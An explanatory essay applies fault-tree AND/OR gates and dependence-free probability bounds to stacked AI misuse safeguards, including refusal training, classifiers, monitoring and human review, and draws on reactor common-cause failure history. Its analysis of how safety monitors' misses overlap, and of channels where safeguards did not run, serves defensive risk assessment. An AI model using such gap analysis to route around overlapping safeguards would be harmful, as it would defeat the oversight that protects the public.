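# How unknown dependence affects redundant and series structures in AI harm trees

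## Harm trees, AND gates and OR gates

A harm tree is a diagram that breaks a harm into the events that lead to it. The top event is the harm itself, such as "a person obtains dangerous technical help from an AI model". The events that could cause it appear below, followed by their own causes, down to events whose probability we can measure or at least estimate. Harm trees come from fault trees, which engineers first drew in 1961 to study a missile launch control system (Jahanian, *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, 2025). *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and its definitions apply to AI unchanged.

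Gates connect the events. The output of an AND gate occurs only if every input occurs. In the handbook's example, a site has two diesel generators and a battery, and it loses all its onsite direct-current power only if both generators and the battery fail. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one input occurs. For example, a valve is stuck shut if its hardware failed, somebody left it closed by mistake, or a test closed it. Reliability engineers call a structure redundant if it fails only when all its parts fail (an AND gate), and series if it fails when any part fails (an OR gate), as a chain does when one link breaks.

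The same equipment can need either an AND gate or an OR gate. In the two-pump example in Schematex's *Fault-tree minimal cut sets*, the gate is AND if one pump can carry the load alone, because pumping stops only when both fail. If the load needs both pumps, the gate is OR, because either pump's failure stops pumping.

Vesely and colleagues add a rule for drawing a tree. Each input of an OR gate is the output event with a more specific cause, as "valve shut by human error" is for "valve shut". The inputs of an AND gate are different events that together cause the output. They also warn that a fault tree covers only the faults its analyst finds credible, so the total leaves out any route that nobody thought of.

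In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) apply a procedure similar to fault tree analysis to cyberattacks assisted by language models. They start from the damaging event and split it into necessary or sufficient components until an expert can estimate each one. Necessary components belong under an AND gate and sufficient ones under an OR gate. They try to avoid steps whose outcome would change the rest of the attack path, and they note that simple ways of combining probabilities in safety arguments often rely on doubtful assumptions of independence.

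### A small tree for misuse

Suppose a person wants help with something dangerous and turns to a model that a company runs on its own servers. The tree might look like this:

- Top event: the person obtains the dangerous help (OR gate over the routes)
  - Route 1, an ordinary account on the company's service (AND gate over the safeguards)
    - access screening admits the person
    - the model's refusal training fails, and the model answers
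    - the real-time classifier lets the exchange through
    - account monitoring does not stop the person in time
    - human review does not stop the person in time
  - Route 2, a channel on which some of these safeguards do not run (AND gate over those that do)
  - Route 3, a different model whose weights anyone can download (AND gate over whatever refusals its developer trained in)

Access screening limits who may use the model or its riskier abilities. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The classifier is a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks the ones it classifies as harmful. Account monitoring checks past traffic for signs of misuse and suspends accounts. Human reviewers read some conversations that the automatic layers have flagged and others that the reviewers choose themselves. If they read only flagged conversations, they could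 not catch anything that every automatic layer had missed.

Companies use stacks much like this one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one for a model with strong hacking abilities. The company layers trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of abuse, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk, and at first gives only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities. It also names two pathways to severe harm, malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model, which would be separate inputs to an OR gate. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists real-time classifier guards, offline monitoring and access controls as protections against help with chemical and biological weapons.

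The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a real counterpart to Route 2. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons did not run on those chats. A tree with only the ordinary route would have left those chats out. The simplest way to draw such a gap is to add a separate route on which the missing layer stops nothing.

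### Miss rates, marginal and conditional

A safeguard's miss rate is the share of harmful attempts it lets through when tested alone. When OpenAI tried to talk its Astra model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, so refusal training had a miss rate of 8.5% on that test. Astra's predecessor refused 59%, a miss rate of 41%.

A miss rate depends on which attempts are tested and what counts as a miss. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. One filter was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 actions that a filter should have blocked. On the part of the collection that covered subjects the rules did not target, they missed 52.9%, with no attacker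 trying to evade them. Yang first counted an action that a filter passed to a human for review as a catch. Counting it as a miss instead reversed five of the study's conclusions.

Some counts of a safeguard's work don't give its miss rate. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 for all kinds of breaches of its terms. This shows that the monitoring layer is active, but nobody knows how many harmful accounts the company never found.

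A layer's marginal probability of failure is easy to confuse with its conditional probability of failure. If a classifier reads 1,000 harmful attempts and misses 100, its marginal probability of missing is 10%. This figure ignores what the other layers did. If the model fails to refuse 100 of the 1,000 attempts, and the classifier misses 30 of those 100, its conditional probability of missing, given that refusal training has failed, is 30%. The two failures are independent if the classifier's miss rate is the same whether or not refusal training failed, which here would mean 10 misses among the 100.

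The gap between the marginal and conditional miss rates can be large. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that each monitor caught the harmful requests a model refused 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as the ones it answered. A monitor adds protection only on the answered requests, but the usual test scores it on all harmful requests together. Its marginal miss rate therefore looks better than the conditional rate that matters inside the stack.

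### In sequence, yet redundant

Safeguards that an attacker meets one after another are redundant, because harm gets through only if all of them fail. Their failures therefore combine through an AND gate. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), using several safeguards in sequence lowers the chance of harm, because the others may still succeed if one fails. Safeguards in sequence are not a "series" structure in the reliability sense, because a series structure fails when any one of its components fails.

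The confusion is about whose failures to count. The attacker must get past every layer, and one failure ends the attempt, so the attacker's plan is a series structure. In a harm tree, the failures are those of the defence.

The order of the layers does not change the gate, because an attempt gets through if and only if every layer would miss it. If an early layer blocks an attempt, a later layer still counts as missing it if that later layer would have let it through. Fault trees do have a special AND gate for events that must occur in a set order, but a stack does not need it, and Vesely and colleagues say that analysts seldom do.

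A legitimate request, by contrast, fails if any one layer wrongly blocks it, so a stack that is redundant against harm is a series structure for false alarms. Yang therefore counts misses and false alarms on separate sets of actions. If the other layers stay the same, adding a layer can only lower the number of harmful attempts that get through and can only raise the number of legitimate requests that are blocked.

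### What separate tests leave open

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that stacking safeguards, or "defence-in-depth", may be needed because individual safeguards have limits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual arithmetic for this approach. If the layers fail independently, the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of their miss rates. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%. We call this figure the independence product.

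Without independence the figure can be something else entirely. Here are three ways in which two layers, each missing 100 of 1,000 attempts, could share out their misses:

| How the misses fall | Both miss | Only layer A misses | Only layer B misses | Neither misses | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On different attempts | 0 | 100 | 100 | 800 | 0% |
| Independently | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 | 1% |
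| On the same attempts | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 10% |

Testing layer A or layer B alone gives a 10% miss rate in every row, so more testing of this kind cannot show which row is correct, or whether the truth lies somewhere between them. The pair catches every one of these attempts if the misses never overlap, but the second layer adds no protection if they coincide.

Yang's measurements include both kinds of pair. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 1.3% (7 of 560), close to the 1.4% given by the product of their miss rates. Two judges that each missed 10.5% both missed the same 5.2% (29 of 560), while the product of their miss rates is 1.1%. Each of these judges missed about half of the actions that the other missed. These figures come from a fixed collection of written actions, whereas an attacker who adapts to the filters could look for actions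 that all of them miss.

Improving a layer's own miss rate does not necessarily help the stack either. Yang added a pack for cloud services to the rules, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when referrals to a human count as misses. Added to any three of the four judges, the larger rule set caught exactly the same escaped actions as the smaller one, because the three judges together already stopped the actions that the pack newly caught.

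### The chain rule

There is a way to multiply that needs no assumption about dependence. For two events the probability that both occur is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and for a stack of n layers, writing M1 for "layer 1 misses" and so on,

P(all miss) = P(M1) × P(M2 given M1) × P(M3 given M1 and M2) × … × P(Mn given that all the earlier layers missed).

This is the chain rule of probability. Vesely and colleagues give it in their handbook, with the practical instruction that when the inputs of an AND gate depend on each other, the condition on each input must include all the preceding inputs, not just the one immediately before it.

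Counts make the rule easy to see. Of 1,000 harmful attempts, layer 1 lets through 100. Layer 2, tested on those 100, lets through 40, and layer 3, tested on those 40, lets through 20. The miss rates are 10%, 40% and 50%, and their product is 2%, which matches the 20 of 1,000 attempts that got through. If each layer had been tested on all 1,000 attempts, all three might have shown a miss rate of 10%. Multiplying those rates instead, as if the layers were independent, would have given 0.1%, which is twenty times too low.

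The uncertainty about a stack arises because people usually measure its layers separately. Yang observes that the number usually reported for a filter is its solo accuracy. One reason is that measuring layers together can take a very large number of attempts. If each of four layers passes a tenth of what reaches it, a tester needs a million harmful attempts to have 100 left on which to measure the fifth. Even two layers can let through too few cases to measure a third well. A filter placed behind Yang's rules and judge would have had only seven cases to be tested on.

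The layers also assess different units, which makes a joint test awkward to design. A refusal test scores single requests, a monitoring team scores accounts over days or weeks, and access screening scores applicants. The chain rule holds only if every factor refers to the same attempts, so the analyst must first define an attempt, for example as one person's whole campaign to get a particular piece of help.

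When only the separate rates exist, what is missing is the overlap between the failures. That overlap enters at both kinds of gate. At an AND gate with two inputs it is the entire answer, P(A and B). At an OR gate, as Jahanian writes the formula, it is a term to subtract:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

How much, then, does it cost at each kind of gate not to know the overlap?

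## 1854 to 1951: limits that hold under any dependence

The separate rates limit the overlap without determining it exactly. George Boole found these limits by counting individuals, in the chapter "Of Statistical Conditions" of *The Laws of Thought* (1854). His algebra of AND and OR underlies every fault tree.

Suppose that in a company of 100 men, 60 have coats and 70 have waistcoats. At most 60 have both, because only 60 have coats. Since 40 men lack a coat and 30 lack a waistcoat, at most 70 lack at least one of the two, so at least 30 have both. In Boole's terms, 60 is the major limit and 30 is the minor limit. The example is adapted from a footnote in which Boole credits the minor limit to Augustus De Morgan, who had applied it to the syllogism that if most men in a company have coats and most have waistcoats, some must have both.

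Dividing the counts by 100 turns them into probabilities. Boole extended the limits to any number of events. The probability that all n events occur is at most the smallest of their probabilities and at least the sum of those probabilities minus (n − 1).

Boole's limits for an OR appear in a problem about two causes. Each cause has a known probability and, when present, produces a certain effect with a known probability. The effect never occurs without at least one of them. He showed that the probability of the effect is at least the larger of the two causes' contributions and at most their sum. If each cause always produces the effect, the effect occurs exactly when at least one cause is present, and the limits become those of an OR gate.

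Boole also wanted a single answer, and for that OR gate his general method gave 1 − (1 − c1)(1 − c2), where c1 and c2 are the probabilities of the causes. This is the value for independent causes, although the problem did not specify independence. Ferson and Sentz (2017), in *Dependence among probability boxes in fault trees*, acknowledge that critics have often called his treatment cavalier or wrong, but credit him with seeing what follows if one assumes nothing about dependence.

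Boole conceded that his limits were not always the narrowest possible. To find the narrowest, he proposed maximizing a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, a method now called linear programming. He had developed the idea in a manuscript that he regretted losing. According to *Bounds for the probability of a union* (Platz, 1982), a survey written for a Nordic reactor safety project, Hailperin formulated the problem as a linear program in 1965.

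### What Fréchet proved

The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales* (1935) that the simple limits are already the narrowest for a single AND or OR gate. Platz credits Boole with the OR limits and Fréchet with the proof that they cannot be improved. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, divide the credit for the AND limits in the same way.

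Fréchet returned to the subject in *Conditions d'existence de systèmes d'événements associés à certaines probabilités* (1940), where Boole heads his list of earlier workers. He calls the assumption of independence "so convenient but so narrow", and he asks the converse question of whether events exist that have a given set of numbers as their probabilities. An interval is the narrowest possible exactly when such events exist for every value inside it.

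In 1951 he carried the AND limits over from pairs of events to pairs of measured quantities. Let F(x) be the probability that a quantity X is at most x, G(y) the probability that a quantity Y is at most y, and H(x, y) the probability that both are true. As *The importance of being the upper bound in the bivariate family* (2006) sets out the result, for every x and y

max(F(x) + G(y) − 1, 0) ≤ H(x, y) ≤ min(F(x), G(y)).

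Wassily Hoeffding had used the same two extremes in 1940 to find the lowest and highest correlation that two quantities can have, which is why the limits are often named after both him and Fréchet. For one fixed x and y, the inequality is Boole's rule for two events, but Fréchet's version covers every x and y at once. Suppose two classifiers each score every request for danger and block it if the score is above a threshold. A miss is a harmful request that scores at or below the threshold, and the inequality limits the joint miss rate at every pair of thresholds a company might choose.

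### The formulas and their proof

Let n events have probabilities p1, p2, …, pn, and write Σp for their sum. Then

- P(all of them occur) lies in [max(0, Σp − (n − 1)), min p]
- P(at least one occurs) lies in [max p, min(1, Σp)]

Each of these is a dependence-free interval, the range of probabilities possible under every kind of dependence, given only the separate rates.

The proof uses two facts. First, an event that can occur only when another does cannot be more probable than the other. Second, the probability that at least one of several events occurs cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities, because adding them counts every such outcome at least once and the overlaps more than once.

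The AND event occurs only when all n events occur, so its probability is at most the smallest p. The OR event occurs whenever any one of them occurs, so its probability is at least the largest p. It is at most the sum of the p values.

The lower limit for the AND gate comes from the probability that at least one of the n events fails to occur. Their individual probabilities of failing to occur are 1 − p1, 1 − p2 and so on, which add up to n − Σp. The probability that at least one fails to occur is therefore at most n − Σp, so the probability that all occur is at least 1 − (n − Σp) = Σp − (n − 1). Platz obtains both AND limits from the OR limits in this way.

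### Arranging the misses on a line

To show that the limits are the narrowest possible, we need a case that reaches each one. Suppose a point is chosen at random on a line of length 1, and each event is the point falling on a particular piece of the line. The probability of an event is then the length of its piece. Fréchet built his events this way in 1940. For a stack of safeguards, each point represents a harmful attempt, and each layer's piece contains the attempts it misses.

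Suppose three layers have miss rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. In the first arrangement, the pieces that represent their misses all start at the left end, so the shortest lies inside the other two. All three layers miss the attempts from 0 to 0.1, and at least one layer misses those from 0 to 0.4. This gives the AND gate its upper limit, min p = 0.1, and the OR gate its lower limit, max p = 0.4.

When the pieces are placed end to end, they cover the line from 0 to 0.7 without overlapping, so the OR probability is the sum of their lengths. If they are too long to fit, the excess continues from the left end, so the pieces cover the whole line and the OR probability is 1.

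To find the lower end of the AND gate, we lay out the complements, the sets of attempts that each layer catches. Their lengths are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Laid end to end, continuing from the left when the line runs out, they cover every point, so each attempt is caught by at least one layer and the AND probability is zero. If the complements are too short to cover the line, the gap contains the attempts that every layer misses. Three layers that each miss 0.9 of attempts have complements of 0.1 each, which cover 0.3 of the line and leave a gap of 0.7. The formula gives the same result, 2.7 − 2 = 0.7.

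Every value between the two ends is also possible, because a biased coin tossed before each draw can determine whether to use the arrangement for the upper end or the one for the lower end. The separate rates stay the same whatever the bias, and changing the bias moves the joint probability smoothly from one end to the other. Someone who knows only the separate rates therefore cannot rule out any value in the interval.

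### A factor of n at one gate, no limit at the other

An interval's absolute width is its upper end minus its lower end, and its ratio width is its upper end divided by its lower end.

For an OR gate with n inputs, the ratio width is at most n, because the lower end is the largest input rate and the upper end is at most the sum of the rates, which cannot exceed n times the largest. The ratio width is exactly n if the rates are equal and add up to no more than 1. For example, three routes at 0.1 give [0.1, 0.3]. Unequal rates make it smaller. Routes at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01 give [0.1, 0.12], a ratio width of 1.2, because the largest route supplies most of the total. The cap at 1 can also make it smaller, as with three routes at 0.5, which give [0.5, 1], a ratio width of 2.

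An AND gate has no such limit. The lower end of its interval is zero whenever Σp ≤ n − 1, which means the average rate is at most 1 − 1/n. That threshold is one half for two layers, two thirds for three and four fifths for five. For example, five safeguards that each miss 80% of attempts could together stop every attempt if each caught a different fifth. Nearly any stack a company would use is below the threshold, so its interval runs from zero to min p and its ratio width is infinite.

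The difference matters because expected harm is proportional to probability. In a tree with only OR gates and known rates, dependence can change expected harm by only a limited factor. At an AND gate, unknown dependence leaves open whether the stacked layers eliminate the harm or do no better than one layer alone.

### The strongest layer sets the upper end

The upper end of the AND interval is the lowest miss rate in the stack, which belongs to the strongest layer. Three safeguards that miss 40%, 10% and 2% of attempts together miss at most 2%, however much their failures overlap, because an attempt that gets through all three must get past the layer that misses 2%. Using the weakest layer's 40% instead is an easy mistake, and it overstates the worst case by a factor of 20.

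The confusion probably comes from the saying about the weakest link, which describes the OR gate. A chain breaks at least as often as its weakest link does, so the largest rate is a lower limit. The formula for the AND gate's upper limit can also mislead because, as Ferson and colleagues remark, it uses the minimum of the rates to give the largest possible probability.

Adding a fourth safeguard that misses 5% leaves the upper end at 2%, and so does cutting the weakest layer's miss rate from 40% to 20%. The upper end falls only if the strongest layer improves or a new layer misses less than 2%. Testing the layers separately therefore can't guarantee a lower miss rate for the stack than for its strongest layer alone. This guarantee covers only the kind of attempts used in the tests. If attackers find requests that the strongest layer usually misses, the upper end for those requests is that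 layer's miss rate on them, unless another layer misses fewer.

Testing two layers together can improve the guarantee for a whole stack, because the stack cannot miss more actions than any two of its layers both miss. In Yang's tests, 1.3% of the actions got past both the text-matching rules and one judge, so any stack that contains both layers misses at most 1.3% of those actions. The two layers' separate miss rates would have guaranteed only a limit of 10.5%.

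Knowing the probability that each pair of events occurs together also narrows the OR interval. Platz gives an example with ten events whose probabilities range from 0.03 to 0.3 and sum to 1.41. The separate probabilities alone give an OR interval of [0.3, 1]. Adding the pairwise probabilities narrows it to [0.578, 0.918] and reduces the ratio width from 3.3 to 1.6.

### Absolute widths

With two events, the AND and OR gates are equally uncertain in absolute terms. Ferson and colleagues take probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, which give [0, 0.001] for the AND gate and [0.002, 0.003] for the OR gate, so both intervals are 0.001 wide. The widths match for any two events because the OR probability is the sum of the two known probabilities minus the AND probability, so any uncertainty about the AND probability carries over in full, with its sign reversed. The uncertainty is larger in relative terms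 at the AND gate, where 0.001 is the whole upper end of the interval, than at the OR gate, where it is half of the lower end.

With three or more small rates, the OR interval is wider than the AND interval in absolute terms. If the rates add up to no more than 1, the AND interval has width min p and the OR interval has width Σp − max p, the sum of all the rates except the largest. That sum has n − 1 terms, each at least min p, so the OR interval is at least n − 1 times as wide.

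| Rates | AND interval | OR interval | Absolute width, AND and OR | Ratio width, AND and OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.002 | [0, 0.001] | [0.002, 0.003] | 0.001 and 0.001 | infinite and 1.5 |
| 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 | [0, 0.001] | [0.003, 0.006] | 0.001 and 0.003 | infinite and 2 |
| three at 0.1 | [0, 0.1] | [0.1, 0.3] | 0.1 and 0.2 | infinite and 3 |
| three at 0.5 | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] | 0.5 and 0.5 | infinite and 2 |
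| three at 0.9 | [0.7, 0.9] | [0.9, 1] | 0.2 and 0.1 | 1.29 and 1.11 |

So it would be wrong to say that unknown dependence matters little at an OR gate. An analyst who needs the total to within 0.01 may be worse off there than at an AND gate with the same inputs. Unknown dependence matters less at the OR gate only when the question is how many times larger or smaller the answer could be. (The table treats the rates as exactly known, and uncertain rates widen both intervals further.)

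### High rates and De Morgan's rule

The last row of the table reverses the earlier pattern. With three events at 0.9, the AND interval is twice as wide as the OR interval in absolute terms, and its lower end is well above zero. For three or more events with equal rates, the OR interval is wider in absolute terms when the rate is below one half, and the AND interval is wider when it is above one half.

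De Morgan's rule explains the reversal. "Not all of the events occur" means the same as "at least one of them fails to occur", so an AND gate for misses is the complement of an OR gate for catches. Suppose three layers each miss an attempt with probability 0.1 and so catch it with probability 0.9. By the OR limits, the probability that at least one layer catches it lies in [0.9, 1]. Subtracting from 1, the probability that all three miss lies in [0, 0.1].

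The subtraction keeps the interval's absolute width but changes the ratio between its endpoints. If a stack stops between 90% and 100% of attempts, the endpoints differ by a factor of only 1.11. The same stack lets through between 0% and 10% of attempts, which is a very large relative difference. The AND interval looks so wide in relative terms because the harm is the rare outcome.

When the events are common, the OR gate has the same problem. If three events each have probability 0.9, the small probability that none occurs can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.1. A harm tree usually has rare events at the bottom and a rare harm at the top, so the problem occurs mainly at its AND gates.

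The AND interval is always at least as wide in ratio as the OR interval, whatever the rates. If the AND interval starts at zero, this is immediate. Otherwise, let q1, …, qn be the probabilities that the events do not occur, with sum Σq. The AND ratio is (1 − max q)/(1 − Σq) and the OR ratio is 1/(1 − min q). The AND ratio is at least as large because (1 − max q)(1 − min q) ≥ 1 − max q − min q ≥ 1 − Σq.

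### Where independence sits

The independence product falls near the bottom of the AND interval when the miss rates are small. For three layers with miss rates of 0.1, the product is 0.001 and the interval runs from 0 to 0.1, so the product is one hundredth of the way up. When the interval starts at zero, the true joint rate divided by the upper end is the share of the strongest layer's misses that all the other layers miss too. Under independence, that share is the product of the other layers' miss rates, here 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the other layers always fail when the strongest layer fails, the share is 1.

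The share differs between Yang's two pairs, though both have the interval [0, 10.5%]. The joint miss rate is about an eighth of the way up the interval for the rules and the judge, and halfway up for the two judges.

When the inputs to an OR gate are rare, assuming independence gives a probability near the top of the interval that holds under any dependence. Three routes with probability 0.1 each give 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, in an interval from 0.1 to 0.3. Rare independent events almost never coincide, so their probabilities nearly add up. Boole observed that as causes become rarer, coincidences between them become rarer much faster, until the effect is as probable as if the causes were mutually exclusive. His conclusion depends on independence, which his method assumed. Two rare causes that always occur together coincide as often as either one occurs, which puts the OR probability at the bottom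 of its interval.

The combinations of basic events that cause a fault tree's top event can depend on each other even when the basic events are independent, and the top event's probability can still be near the upper end of the OR interval. Platz computes a tree in which every basic event is independent and has probability 0.1. Ten combinations can cause the top event, and they depend on each other because many basic events belong to several of them. The OR interval runs from 0.01, the probability of the most likely combination, to 0.0631, the sum of all ten. The exact probability of the top event is 0.058, about nine tenths of the way up the interval.

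Assuming independence therefore risks a different error at each gate. At an OR gate, the independence value is too low by at most a factor of about 1.58, whatever the rates and the dependence. This is because 1 − p ≤ e^(−p), so the independence value is at least 1 − e^(−Σp), which is at least 1 − 1/e (about 0.63) times the upper end of the possible range. It can also be too high, by at most a factor of n. At an AND gate, it can be too low by a factor of up to one divided by the product of all the miss rates except the lowest. For three layers at 0.1, that factor is 100, and it grows with each added layer.

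Two events are positively dependent if they occur together at least as often as independence predicts. The independence product then becomes the lower end of the AND interval, and the independence value becomes the upper end of the OR interval. With more than two events, the same result follows from a stronger condition called association. Platz reports that Esary and Proschan used this condition in 1970 to tighten the OR limit. Evidence of positive dependence therefore rules out the best cases for a stack but does not change the worst case.

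When two events are rare, the probability that both occur can be far above its value under independence but only slightly below it. Ferson and colleagues show that the correlation between two events, each scored 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not, cannot always range from −1 to 1. For events with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22, it ranges from −0.339 to 0.831. For two events with probabilities of 0.01, the same formula gives a range from about −0.01 to 1. A correlation of only 0.1 between these two events raises the probability of both from 0.0001 to 0.00109, almost eleven times the value under independence, and lowers the probability of at least one from 0.0199 to 0.0189.

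## 1975 to 1986: shared failures in reactors and redundant software

Designers of nuclear reactors install several pumps where one would be enough, and the fault tree joins the pumps' failures with an AND gate. Multiplying the failure probabilities gives a very small probability that all the pumps fail. But a flood in the pump room, a batch of faulty relays or a technician who repeats one mistake on every pump can stop all of them. When several components fail through one shared cause, it is called a common-cause failure. Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, trace the first article on the subject to an engineer named Epler, who doubted that reliability calculations covering only random failures were of much use.

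### The Reactor Safety Study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report, estimated how often the core of a commercial reactor would melt. No commercial reactor had suffered a core melt, so the analysts calculated the rate from the failure rates of pumps, valves and relays and the rates of human error. Their estimate was 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one melt per 20,000 years of running one reactor. The figure appears in the commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975).

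Appendix IV, the second half of the volume that opens with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data* (1975), covers shared failures. For components that must all fail, the analysts at first used the upper end of the AND interval, the smallest single failure probability, only as a check. Suppose two pumps each fail to start on 1 demand in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on 1 demand in a million, but the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. If the whole system already fails once in 1,000 demands for other reasons, complete dependence between the pumps can at most double that rate, so an analyst who needs only the order of magnitude can stop there. If the system fails much less often, the analyst has to find out how the pumps could fail together.

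For many systems the check found no problem. One reason, given in a footnote, is that the fault trees already contained components whose failure alone would bring down the system. A shared cause can at worst make a double failure as likely as a single failure.

The limit holds only if each component's failure probability already includes the shared cause, or if the cause is too rare to change that probability noticeably. If the pumps' failure rate of 1 in 1,000 comes from tests in a dry building, it leaves out floods, in which both pumps could fail far more often.

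### A compromise between the ends

The check did flag some human errors, changes in the environment and external events. If further investigation produced nothing better, the analysts used a range for the joint probability. Its upper end was again the smallest single probability. Its lower end was the product of the single probabilities, which is the value under independence, although the true lower limit is usually zero. Using the product as the lower end assumes positive dependence, which is reasonable for pumps in one building.

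As a best estimate they took the geometric midpoint of the range, which is the square root of the product of its two ends. (They fitted a log-normal curve, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and used its median.) They adjusted the range when they had reason to think the true value lay toward one end. In one of their examples, each of two sets of amplifiers has a 1 in 1,000 probability that a technician has calibrated it wrongly in the unsafe direction. The probability that both sets are miscalibrated this way ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, with a midpoint of about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

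For three events with a probability of 1 in 100 each, the probability that all three occur is 10⁻⁶ if they are independent and can be as high as 10⁻², the smallest single probability. The compromise is the square root of the product of these two values, or 10⁻⁴. Even if the true value lies between them, the compromise could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

This calculation uses no measurement of dependence. For n events with the same probability p, the midpoint is p^((n+1)/2), so three events count as two independent ones and five count as three. Each extra component therefore multiplies the estimate by √p, whether or not it shares the others' weaknesses, while the upper limit stays the same.

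The result also depends heavily on the choice of curve. Samanta and Mitra fitted several other curves to the same kind of range. The median of a normal curve is the ordinary average of the two ends, which for the three events is about 0.005, fifty times the geometric midpoint. They also point out that the geometric midpoint falls with the independence product, so it increasingly underestimates joint failures as the components become more reliable.

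### The fire at Browns Ferry

On March 22, 1975, seven months before the study's final version, a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) call it the most serious accident at a commercial light-water reactor in the United States up to that time. A human error started the fire. The plant had broken the rules that require the cables of redundant safety systems to be kept apart so that one fire could not disable them all, and systems that were supposed to be independent failed together.

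The reactor had eleven relief valves, which the operators needed to keep the pressure low. Seven failed early in the fire. The other four worked for five and a half hours and then failed too. The only remaining source of cooling water was a control rod drive pump, which was too small to cool the reactor in the long run. The staff repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

In their final report, the study's analysts calculated a probability of about 1 in 300 that the fire would have led to a core melt. They assumed that the last four valves failed at a random time, after five and a half hours on average. This implied a 63% probability that the valves would have failed sooner, when the reactor was boiling off its water faster. Lewis and colleagues rejected this reasoning because the valves had not failed at random. The valves ran on compressed air from one shared tank, and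 frequent use had emptied it. By the same logic, they wrote, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of gas would have a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

In a fault tree, the shared tank belongs beside the AND gate, as another input to an OR gate. The last four valves stop working if each of them breaks down separately or if the tank runs empty. Appendix IV has a formula for this, which for two components is approximately

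P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + the sum, over all shared causes, of P(cause) × P(A and B given the cause).

If a shared cause that always stops both pumps is present on 1 demand in 10,000, the joint failure probability is 0.000001 + 0.0001, about 100 times the independence product. The shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each pump's failures, so separate records of the two pumps would hardly reveal it. The analysts made little use of the formula, which requires a list of the shared causes and a probability for each.

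A reader of the study would not have identified fire as an important way for an accident to start. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, adding a fire like the one at Browns Ferry did not significantly change the study's results. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the total risk as the study concluded.

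### The verdict of 1978

The Commission had set up the review group in 1977 and chosen earlier critics of the study, earlier defenders and people who had taken no part in the dispute. The group found the method of fault trees and event trees sound and wanted the Commission to use it more widely. (An event tree traces what could follow from one event.) It also found that the study had treated common-cause failure inadequately and that its error bands were too narrow, including the factor of 5 it gave for the core-melt probability. The reviewers could not say what the right factor was.

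They could not tell whether the core-melt probability itself was too high or too low. Poor treatment of shared failures might have made it too low, but it might also have been too high because the study gave operators almost no credit for improvising, which is how the staff at Browns Ferry saved their reactor.

The reviewers criticized the geometric midpoint most harshly, writing that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They used the study's own example of three neighboring control rods, which must slide into the core to stop the nuclear reaction. Each rod fails to do so about once in 10,000 times. If the rods are independent, all three fail with a probability of 10⁻¹². For the upper end, the analysts assumed that all three would fail on 1% of the occasions when one did, which gives 10⁻⁶. That 1% was a judgment, since the single-rod rate alone implies only that the probability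 is at most 10⁻⁴. The geometric midpoint is 10⁻⁹, while the ordinary average of the same two numbers is 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times higher.

They considered the lower end absurdly low, and it pulled the midpoint down. Where data are scarce, they recommended giving bounds without a best estimate, carrying those bounds through the rest of the calculation and seeing how they affect the conclusion. They added that the bounds must be narrow enough to be useful. This is hard for an AND gate when only the inputs' separate rates are known.

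They advised dealing with common causes through the events that start them, such as fires, floods, earthquakes, explosions and human errors. Redundancy protects a plant well against separate breakdowns, but not against a fire that reaches every cable.

### The beta factor

Reactor analysts then replaced the compromise with a number estimated from failure records. Fleming, an engineer at Gulf General Atomics, developed the beta-factor model, in which beta is the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes it shares with identical components. The model assumes that a shared cause stops all of them at once. Suppose three identical components each have a probability of 0.01 of failing during some period, and beta is 0.1. Shared causes then account for 0.001 of each component's 0.01, so all three fail together with a probability of about 0.001. Three independent failures add less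 than one in a million. A fourth identical component would leave the result almost unchanged, because the shared cause would stop it too. Samanta and Mitra report that Fleming and a colleague found values of beta between 0.1 and 0.2 for six types of component. They object that the method gives the same weight to an event that stops two components out of three as to one that stops all three. Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues (1988) wrote a full procedure for the nuclear industry, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*.

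| Method, for three components at 0.01 each | Probability that all three fail | Multiple of the independence product |
|---|---|---|
| Independence product | 0.000001 | 1 |
| Geometric midpoint | 0.0001 | 100 |
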